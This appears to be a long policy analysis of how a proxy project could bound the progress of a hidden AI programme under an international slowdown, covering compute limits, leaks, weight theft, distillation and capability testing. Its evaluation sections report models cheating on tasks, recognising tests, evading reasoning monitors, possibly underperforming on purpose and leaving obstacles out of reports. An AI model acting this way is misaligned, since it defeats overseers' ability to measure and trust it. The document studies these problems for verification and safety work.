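Barnett reaches a less reassuring conclusion about limits on chips. His study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 covers 36 pre-training innovations and uses the original papers to estimate how much compute each took to develop. Nine took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments used to develop the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could repeat them in 28 hours.

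Besides the limit of eight H100s, Barnett considered a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Developers could also have made about half of the innovations under that limit. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method may overstate the effect of the limits, because researchers facing a limit would use their chips more carefully.

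However, his figures leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea still works in large models. Each of these could take much more compute than the successful experiment in a published paper. The figures also leave out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The compute behind a typical innovation is also rising quickly. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total operations grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and a hidden programme with 500,000 H100s could run 500 such projects at once. If the trend continued, a single project would need all of the programme's chips by about 2036, so over a slowdown that long, the programme would find it steadily harder to make its own discoveries.

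Gundlach and colleagues studied how much innovations help at different scales. Earlier work by Ho and colleagues had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well as before. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. This was less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for other innovations, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

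They then compared the LSTM and the transformer at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from about 8-fold at the weaker of two performance levels to 29-fold at the stronger. Extrapolating this trend to typical training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

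Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more than small ones from better algorithms, and that limits on compute could substantially slow further progress. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

A hidden programme with 500,000 H100e would not be small in this sense. It could complete the typical 2023 training run that the extrapolation refers to (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP) in just over a minute, so it would get the full benefit of the transformer and other known methods. Its disadvantage would be missing out on newer methods that help only in training runs larger than it can carry out, and that it might not recognise in smaller tests.

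A new method might help a programme with 500,000 chips but not a laboratory with 100, so the proxy would need enough chips to test promising methods at the hidden programme's full scale.

### When AI systems do the research

Automating research could worsen the hidden programme's chip shortage, because the AI systems doing the research need chips. But it could also help the programme overcome the shortage, since each improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which may then find the next improvement sooner. Forethought thinks this feedback could be strong enough for progress to accelerate even with no new chips, and that the first AI systems able to automate AI development fully might produce much more advanced ones within months.

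Suppose AI systems do all the research, and every gain in efficiency makes both their labour and their experiments proportionally more productive. Under the growth equation, progress then accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 is just below the threshold, but much too uncertain to rule out acceleration. If better algorithms make only the AI systems' labour more productive, and not their experiments, the figure to compare with 1 falls to 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, and progress clearly slows.

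Acceleration would make the operators' estimates much less stable. If returns diminish, a programme gradually narrows the efficiency gap with one that uses the same methods but can run twice as many AI researchers. Acceleration would instead widen a small early lead, so a proxy that starts slightly behind the hidden programme could soon be far behind.

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said it expected this change sooner than it had three months earlier, when it published its model. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over the programming side of AI research, from late 2029 to an earlier date. These dates are forecasts. To measure how much AI systems speed up research, a proxy project could have matched teams work with different AI models or different numbers of copies.

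A hidden programme's progress would depend partly on which AI systems it could use. Plan A would let companies sell expert-level models, but a member of the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden programme would find it very hard to use them for forbidden research unnoticed, because inspectors would monitor their use. If so, the programme would have to run its own AI researchers on its own chips. If the monitoring failed, the programme could use AI researchers running in declared data centres and keep its own chips for experiments, which would remove much of its disadvantage. A proxy project with no access to outside models would not test this possibility.

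### A sudden method that needs few chips

The calculations so far treat progress as a gradual series of savings, as older forecasting work did. For example, a framework published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, assumes that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging current kinds of system rather than by discovering a new kind.

Some critics of Plan A believe this leaves out the greatest danger. They argue that researchers could discover a different way of learning, perhaps one closer to the brain's, that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. They expect the discovery to come from work on very small models, which controls on large data centres would not prevent. Under Plan A the discoverers would have to publish it, and critics have suggested that tens of thousands of groups might then be able to build superintelligence.

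In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project says that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare. He argues that people have long been free to look for brain-like designs, and that their failure so far suggests the problem is hard. He would worry more if he had reason to expect much more effort to go into the search under Plan A than before, and he accepts that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier.

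The history of the transformer gives some support to both sides. Its inventors needed very few chips, as the critics would expect. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, the only laboratory with the transformer in 2023 could have matched rivals that still used the LSTM and had 352 times its compute, which would have more than made up for a 200-fold shortage. But the advantage was much smaller in small models, so the transformer would not have let a group with a few chips beat the large companies. Google also published the transformer in 2017, so nobody had it to themselves.

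The record allows a very rough estimate of the risk. If the whole field makes one discovery as important as the transformer every ten years, and the hidden programme does research 14 times more slowly, the programme would have about a 7 per cent chance of making such a discovery during a ten-year pause. The chance is 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 2 per cent at 0.7. All three figures depend on a single historical case.

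They also assume that major discoveries depend on chips as much as ordinary progress does, which the critics deny. If such discoveries depend mainly on the number of talented people working on them, a hidden programme with a tenth of the field's researchers would have a tenth of the field's chance of success, however few chips it had. AI systems that do research could raise that chance. The AI Futures Project's point about effort is weaker in a world with millions of expert-level AI systems, unless their owners and inspectors can keep them from working on new learning methods.

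The group's best estimate is that a hidden programme has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. That chance would be higher if sudden discoveries were more common, or needed fewer chips, than the group thinks.

A proxy project could test new ideas from the open literature using as many chips as the hidden programme is likely to have. It might show that an idea dismissed after small tests works well at that scale. If the proxy's own researchers made a major discovery, states would know that one was possible and could shorten the pause or tighten their controls.

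Years without a discovery would prove much less. Suppose three proxy teams worked for five years and none found a major new method. If such discoveries arrive at random at a constant average rate, 15 team-years without one would put the rate below 0.2 per team per year with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate of 0.2, a hidden team of the same kind would still have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in five years. To bring the upper limit on that chance down to 10 per cent, the operators would need about 140 team-years without a discovery.

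## What a hidden programme could learn or steal from others

A hidden programme could use other people's methods and training data, stolen models, or the answers of models it can use but doesn't possess. In the earlier example, a programme with a 200th of the declared projects' compute would need about 68 years to make up the shortage through its own research, but less than five years if every new method reached it from outside. If the proxy project lacks the same help, its bound will be too low.

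### Methods

AI methods are harder to protect than the files that contain a trained model, because they also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a researcher can often explain one in a single conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND list 44 ways an attacker could obtain such methods. The experts they consulted thought that spying and staff carelessness were highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of ability. The RAND team thinks ordinary precautions would reduce the risk substantially, but keeping methods from the most capable states might require isolated buildings, government vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

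A hidden programme that copies a method doesn't have to repeat the experiments that led to it, including the failed ones. The programme still needs chips to train its own model with the method.

The proxy's operators could give their team everything the declared projects publish, on the day it appears. Unpublished methods are harder to handle, because nobody knows which ones have leaked. If the operators assume that half have leaked, they should favour the most valuable ones when choosing which to share with the team, since a good spy would target those.

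### Training data and environments

Developers train models on text and, increasingly, in environments, which are simulated tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, paired with software that grades each attempt. Someone who steals a library of environments doesn't have to hire experts to write the tasks or use compute to test them.

Large datasets are harder to smuggle out than ideas. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, proposes to keep some datasets in a closed database even where nearly all research is public. It would also limit data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, 100 terabytes would take just over three years to get out, but one terabyte would take only 12 days. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill a terabyte, so the limit protects them only if a thief can't use much of the connection. With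 1 per cent of it, a terabyte would take more than three years. The plan would auction the capacity and put a copy of everything sent in a public record, so a large theft would be expensive and somebody might notice it.

A state could also copy its own companies' data before the deal took effect, and later limits would not remove that copy. To match this, the proxy's operators would have to ask those companies for the data they held on the day of signing. The companies might refuse because the data is valuable, and the proxy would then start with less data than the hidden programme.

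### Stolen and openly released models

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, train it further and study how it works. A thief avoids having to train the model from scratch, which could take 50 years for a programme with a 200th of the declared projects' chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model. The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, and will fall behind again as the declared projects improve, unless the model helps to build a better one.

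AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying a model's files would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access, and suggests heavily fortified data centres modelled on the rooms where American agencies handle secrets. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that companies aren't preparing well enough to stop theft by the most capable states, although solving the problem needs no new science. The AI Futures Project says it is an open question whether the parties could tell early on if theft can be prevented. In its scenario, they soon become confident that it can, and resume building larger models in January 2030.

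A hidden programme can get somewhat weaker models without stealing anything, because anyone can download the weights of open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. In the newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

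Other measurements give a longer lag. In May, Epoch AI found that the lag on its index of general capability had averaged four months since January. For cyber skills, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure in October for the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

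The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka's 93 days may therefore be too short as a general estimate. A cautious operator might use it anyway, because a shorter lag gives the hidden programme a better starting model.

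The lag could also grow. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of which are open. It cited tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against imitation. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights.

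Plan A would protect the weights of the best models from theft by states, which seems incompatible with releasing them openly. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so every hidden programme could start with the best open model available when the deal began. The proxy's operators can give it the same model for free.

To imitate a theft, the proxy's organisers would have to give it a declared project's best model. They could reduce the danger by putting the proxy's chips in the data centre that already holds the model's weights, so that nobody has to copy the weights elsewhere. They would also have to choose when the imaginary theft happens. A team that got the model in the first year would probably end up far ahead of one that got it in the fifth, so the cautious choice is to imitate an early theft, then another whenever a much better model appears.

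### Imitating a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Williams reports in the *Spectator* that the White House has accused Beijing of "industrial-scale" theft by this method. PromptRiskDB, a database of AI security incidents, summarises a February 2026 report in which the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries, or roughly 670 per account. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

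Distillation replaces some of the examples that a developer would otherwise have to write or buy. It doesn't replace the chips for training, and the imitator usually learns only part of what the original can do. If the Chinese lag grows from between three and six months to nine months, the increase would be a crude sign of how much imitation helps. But chip restrictions tightened at the same time, so the effects of imitation and chip supply are hard to separate.

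Plan A can't completely stop a hidden programme from training on frontier models' answers, known as distillation, because the plan is meant to let the public keep using those models. Its data centres would accept almost any question and let only the model's answers out. Companies would keep records of high-risk uses, but could offer some older models without storing what customers ask, which would make copying those models harder to detect. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to put a limit on what a programme can gain from distillation.

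A proxy project could help estimate how much a hidden programme could learn from declared models. The operators could let one team send 16 million queries to those models through ordinary accounts, with the companies' defences switched on, and give a second team no access. The companies would also learn how well their defences work.

### Adding up the leaks

The earlier estimates that 38, 24 or 7 per cent of progress would reach hidden programmes in a usable form come from one of Plan A's co-authors and cover three ways of running AI research under the deal. Under total research transparency, companies publish their code and methods but keep weights and some data closed. Under filtered transparency, the public sees only reports that both governments have approved. Under algorithmic security, the public learns almost nothing about the research.

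| Regime | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total usable by hidden programmes | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The co-author assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. A thief gets the benefit of the training compute by stealing the weights. For total research transparency, the sum is

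(0.5 × 67%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 33.5% + 5% = 38.5%,

which the co-author gives as 38 per cent. The original table heads the column with 67, 47 and 14 per cent as the fraction "defended", but the totals work only if those are the shares that leak. If they were the shares defended, algorithmic security would leak 43 per cent, more than either of the more open regimes. *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists the same three figures as the fraction leaked. It calls them very rough best guesses, and says that their authors are not security experts. The other figures in the table are the co-author's own judgements.

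A single average also represents theft poorly. If the 10 per cent for weights means one chance in ten that a thief gets everything, a hidden programme would usually have 33.5 per cent of all progress, but occasionally 83.5 per cent. A proxy that received 38 per cent would match neither case. The operators would do better to run one proxy without a stolen model and, if they can protect it, another with one.

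For methods alone, we can convert the shares into years. Suppose the declared projects keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, and the hidden programme makes its own gains at a 14th of their speed. It would then make up its original 200-fold shortage in about 6.5 years if 67 per cent of the declared projects' gains leaked, 9 years at 47 per cent, and 23 years at 14 per cent. Without leaks, it would take about 68 years. The hidden programme's own research contributes little in the two more open regimes, so an error in the leakage estimate would affect the proxy's result more than an error in the research elasticity.

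### Why publish anything

The strictest secrecy would best limit what hidden programmes could learn, but it would also make it harder for regulators to decide which models and methods are safe. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and couldn't simply ask them to describe how they trained their models. For months, only a few of its staff could discuss the answers. In one exercise, an employee kept what he had learned secret from his manager for three weeks. When METR could talk to other experts, they raised considerations it had missed.

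The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden programmes. By the co-author's figures, moving from filtered to total transparency would raise leakage by 14 percentage points and the information available to the public by 50 points. That looks like a good trade, but a point of leakage could do much more harm than a point of public information does good.

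Openness might also slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a new method if its competitors can copy it at once. If total transparency slowed the discovery of new methods by more than about 30 per cent, fewer methods would leak than under filtered transparency, even though a larger share of them would. Critics of Plan A expect less of a slowdown, because researchers have often given away important ideas, including the transformer, and others have built on them.

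### More compute or better methods

Plan A tries to reduce the damage from leaks by relying less on new methods and more on added chips, which inspectors can count and guard. If compute supplied 80 per cent of progress instead of half, the share of total progress that leaks under full transparency would fall from 38 to about 21 per cent. The scenario's regulators also steer companies towards improvements that a small programme can't easily use, such as methods that work only in very large training runs.

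Tom Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He reads the scenario as giving the world about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and another 100 times as much by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. A state that broke away could also use any published method that regulators had banned.

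Davidson's speeds come from extending a rule for a tenfold difference to a 10,000-fold one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the explosion would take five weeks in 2033 and about four days in 2040, which would still leave other states very little time. Under Plan A, each side could respond by destroying the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating and act within days, and especially that they would choose to act, since both sides would lose their data centres and much of the industry that depends on them.

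Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first: adding no more chips and improving models slowly through better methods. This would keep the option of adding compute later, whereas few governments would agree to scrap data centres they had already built. He concedes that more progress would leak to hidden programmes. If methods supplied 80 per cent of progress, about 56 per cent of all progress would leak under full transparency. To limit this, he suggests tighter security and methods designed to run badly on the chips a hidden programme is likely to have.

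The choice depends partly on which failure is more likely. The co-author who made the leakage estimates puts the chance that a hidden programme overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 per cent. Another Plan A co-author puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within its first ten years at about 50 per cent. These are again personal judgements, but they support Davidson's concern. A proxy could improve the estimate for hidden programmes, but it would provide little evidence about the chance of a breakdown.

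### Leaks from the proxy project

The proxy's own discoveries would be especially useful to a hidden programme. Many of the declared projects' methods may need more chips than the hidden programme has, but the proxy's team would have developed and tested its methods on roughly the number the hidden programme has. The team would also be allowed to exceed the limits on declared projects. A leak of its methods would undo much of the benefit of steering declared research towards very large training runs.

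Leaks would also make the bound too low. Suppose a proxy and a hidden programme make different discoveries, and a share q of the proxy's discoveries leaks to the hidden programme. To stay level, the proxy must be 1/(1 − q) times as fast as the hidden programme would be alone, because a faster proxy also leaks more. At an elasticity of 0.5, the proxy needs about 1.35 times the hidden programme's compute if 14 per cent leaks, and about 9 times if 67 per cent leaks. Some discoveries would overlap, which would lower these figures, but the operators would need extra compute to allow for luck.

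The harm from a leak at the proxy project depends on what else the hidden programme could steal. A proxy of the hidden programme's size works at one-fourteenth of the declared projects' speed. While those projects are advancing under Plan A, even a complete leak from the proxy would add only about a tenth as much as the 67 per cent already leaking from them. Under the MIRI draft, the proxy might be the only legal project still doing frontier research, and a complete leak could double the hidden programme's speed. The same would be true under Plan A once the declared models had reached their ceiling.

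Full secrecy would do most to prevent this. The team would live and work at a guarded site, and the operators would announce only whether the project had passed a dangerous level. But each state would want its own inspectors there, and a state with a hidden programme could question its inspectors when they came home. *AI 2040 transparency plan* predicts that people who regularly enter and leave a research site will report most of its methods to their governments. The inspectors would therefore have to stay inside too, and outsiders would have to trust an announcement they couldn't check.

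Reports of test results would show states how fast the proxy was improving and whether it was close to a dangerous level, without explaining how it got there. They would still help a hidden programme a little. A sudden jump in the scores would reveal that a major discovery was possible with that number of chips, and a team that knows the discovery is possible will look harder for it. Somebody could also hide a message in a long report. A short table in a fixed format would limit this, because it has no room for a model's weights, though it might hide a few words about a method.

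Delayed publication would let outside experts check whether the proxy team had worked well or had missed something obvious, but the hidden programme could also read the papers. In the earlier example, a proxy with ten times the hidden programme's compute reached a milestone after 6 months, and the hidden programme reached it after 36. If the operators published each method after a year, the hidden programme would have all of them by month 18. The warning would shrink from 30 months to 12 months plus the time the hidden programme needed to train a model. To preserve the full warning, the operators would have to wait at least 30 months, and longer if the hidden programme might be slower than they assumed.

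Reporting only test results seems the best default. The operators could keep the full records sealed and publish a method once the declared projects had independently found and published it, since a hidden programme would then learn very little from the operators' version. Under the MIRI draft, the declared projects might never publish it, because they would no longer be looking for such methods.

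## Measuring the proxy and allowing for its differences from a hidden programme

If the operators publish little except test results, the bound can be no better than the tests. They have to choose which abilities to measure and get the model to perform as well as it can on them. They then have to correct for how a hidden programme would differ from the proxy project.

### What to test

The ability to do AI research probably matters most, because it speeds up later AI progress. Cyber skills could help a state steal models or disable a rival's data centres, and skill in weapons-relevant science could shift the balance of power even if AI progress stopped there. The operators would also test how long a model can work without help, since that determines how much a small secret staff could do with it.

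A model can be much further along in one of these fields than in another, so each needs its own curve. OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are Critical (the top level) for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. Some fields are also easier to test. Testers can measure a model's cyber skills fairly directly by letting it attack a practice network. They can't let it make a weapon, so they have to rely on exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and allow for a larger error.

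The most direct test of AI research ability is real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. A proxy's operators could avoid this by giving agents the same set of tasks each time.

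Choosing what to work on is harder to test than doing the work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new tests of AI ability. METR staff judged none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The operators could also measure how much AI speeds up the project as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted this with unusual access to a company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

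Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have exaggerated, or a shortage of something else, such as chips for experiments, may have kept most of the extra work from speeding up progress. In either case, a proxy project that measured its acceleration by asking its staff could get a figure six times too high.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the details could show other developers how to go faster. Sealing a proxy project's records would likewise prevent outsiders from fully checking its results.

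People who see the same evidence may still disagree about whether a model has reached a given level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes setting the level at which staff must report far below the level at which work must stop, which would leave time for such arguments. She also wants reports at fixed intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a listed ability appears. In 2025 the companies' own factors ranged from 2 at OpenAI to 6 at Google DeepMind. A proxy could use all of these triggers, because quarterly tests alone might miss a sudden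 advance for almost three months.

### One model, three time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks that people have also done, then fitting a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time, and b shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

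In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, for example, it looked for hidden answers instead of solving the problem. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
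|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If time horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America says they did on METR's original chart, 11.3 and 270 hours are a year and a half of progress apart. States relying on a proxy whose results varied this much could disagree by a year and a half about how long they had left.

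Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success makes the estimate too high if it couldn't. For an upper bound the operators would want the higher figure, but 270 hours is far outside what the tasks can measure, since the longest take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It would be better to close the loopholes and repeat the tests. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the exact wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

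Even without this problem, the estimates have become less precise. METR gave OpenAI's older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower end, compared with less than five times for the older model. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests include few very long tasks and that testers often have to guess how long these would take a person. METR's November update added longer tasks, which should help.

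The human times also introduce errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that is about five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks. The operators can therefore probably trust the trend in a proxy's results more than any single result.

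But equal steps on the trend line may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A proxy passing through an easy stretch would appear to be accelerating, and a forecast based on that period would be too high.

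In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tests greatly overstate the length of task that AI can manage in real research. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier. If he is right, a bound based on time horizons would be too high. However, a hidden programme could reorganise its research around the kinds of task its models do well, so the operators should be careful about lowering the bound in response to his argument.

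### Elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A small testing budget is one cause of weak elicitation. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. A hidden programme could spend at least that much on its most important problems, so a test with a budget of $100 per task would understate what the programme could do.

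When a computer can check the answer, a hidden programme can keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time would have a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 50 attempts. The proxy project's operators should therefore report how success rises with spending, up to what a hidden programme could afford.

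A proxy project could estimate how much its testing misses by giving the same model to two groups of testers who don't share methods. If one group measured a time horizon of 10 hours and the other measured 20, weak elicitation would have made the first group's figure too low by at least a factor of two. The true figure could be higher than 20 hours, because both groups might have overlooked something. The groups should also be free to train the model further on similar tasks, as a hidden programme would.

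A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance because low scores lead to fewer restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5, in which METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though the review also found many cases of cheating.

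Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is honest. In the report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested, and is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries that it may have underperformed deliberately. But a small drop is weak evidence of this, since scores vary anyway.

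The proxy's operators could also compare their model's test results with its performance in the project's everyday research. If it did much better at research than in tests, they would have reason to distrust the tests. As another check, they could train a copy of the model on correct answers to a few problems. If the copy's scores on unrelated problems then rose sharply, the model probably had the ability all along.

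A government could also interfere by giving the testers an older, weaker model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running tests in a protected area of the chip that can confirm the tested model is the one in use. But it warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a capable state.

### Differences that change the hidden programme's speed

Splitting its chips across several sites would slow a hidden programme mainly in its largest training runs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Sending that much data between sites over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, which is too long to repeat after every training step. The programme would have to use methods that exchange results less often, which might be less efficient. Small experiments fit on one site, so they would be slowed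 much less. To match this, the proxy's operators could slow the connections between its chips during large training runs.

Keeping staff in separate groups also slows research, because the groups repeat each other's work. If four equal groups shared nothing, each would progress like a programme with a quarter of the chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, each would work at half speed, or more slowly if it was also short of people. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since managers could pass on the most important results.

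Secrecy may hinder a hidden programme less as AI systems take over more of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI workforce may be better at keeping secrets than a human one. A programme that used mostly AI researchers could share everything among them and admit only a few trusted people. If the operators estimated the effect of secrecy from past projects with human staff, they would then overestimate it and set the bound too low.

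A hidden programme can't advertise for staff, but a state can recruit them in other ways. Lohn (2026) told an American congressional commission in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that the Chinese Communist Party had tempted some AI researchers to China and coerced others, and that American policies had helped by repelling foreign talent. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, says they have world-class talent and that a lack of compute holds them back. It would therefore be unwise to assume a hidden Chinese team would be weak.

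Ageing chips would slow a hidden programme surprisingly little. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have 60 per cent left after ten years. At an elasticity of 0.5, its research would still run at 77 per cent of the original speed. The operators could copy this loss by switching off the proxy's chips at the same rate.

Ignoring safety would free up staff and chips for a hidden programme. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026. If a proxy used a fifth of its staff and chips for such work, it would lose roughly a fifth of its speed at most, assuming speed rises no faster than resources. But skipping safety could also slow the hidden programme. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and a team that trusted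 such reports could spend months building on a false result.

A proxy team that knows it is in a test may work less urgently than people whose government expects them to win a race. Prizes or competition between teams might help. The operators could estimate the remaining difference by asking the team to repeat something that a declared company of similar size had done. If the company took 10 months and the proxy took 12, the operators might treat the hidden programme as 1.2 times as fast as the proxy.

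Multiplying these corrections gives a rough overall figure. The values in this example are invented.

| Difference | Hidden programme's speed relative to the proxy's |
|---|---|
| Scattered sites and separated staff | 0.7 |
| Failing chips | 0.8 |
| Freedom from safety rules | 1.25 |
| Better staff | 1.2 |
| Greater urgency | 1.2 |
| All five together | 1.0 |

Here the differences cancel out, but the result is still uncertain. If each value could typically be wrong by a factor of 1.3, independently of the others, the total could typically be wrong by a factor of 1.8. There would then be a 5 per cent chance that the hidden programme was more than 2.6 times as fast as the proxy. The margin would have to cover this uncertainty as well as luck.

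### When AI systems run the research

A state willing to risk losing control of its AI systems could let them choose experiments, rewrite training code and train their successors with almost no human review. The proxy's operators might not be allowed to take that risk.

Today's figures don't show how much difference this would make. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes passages saying that Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

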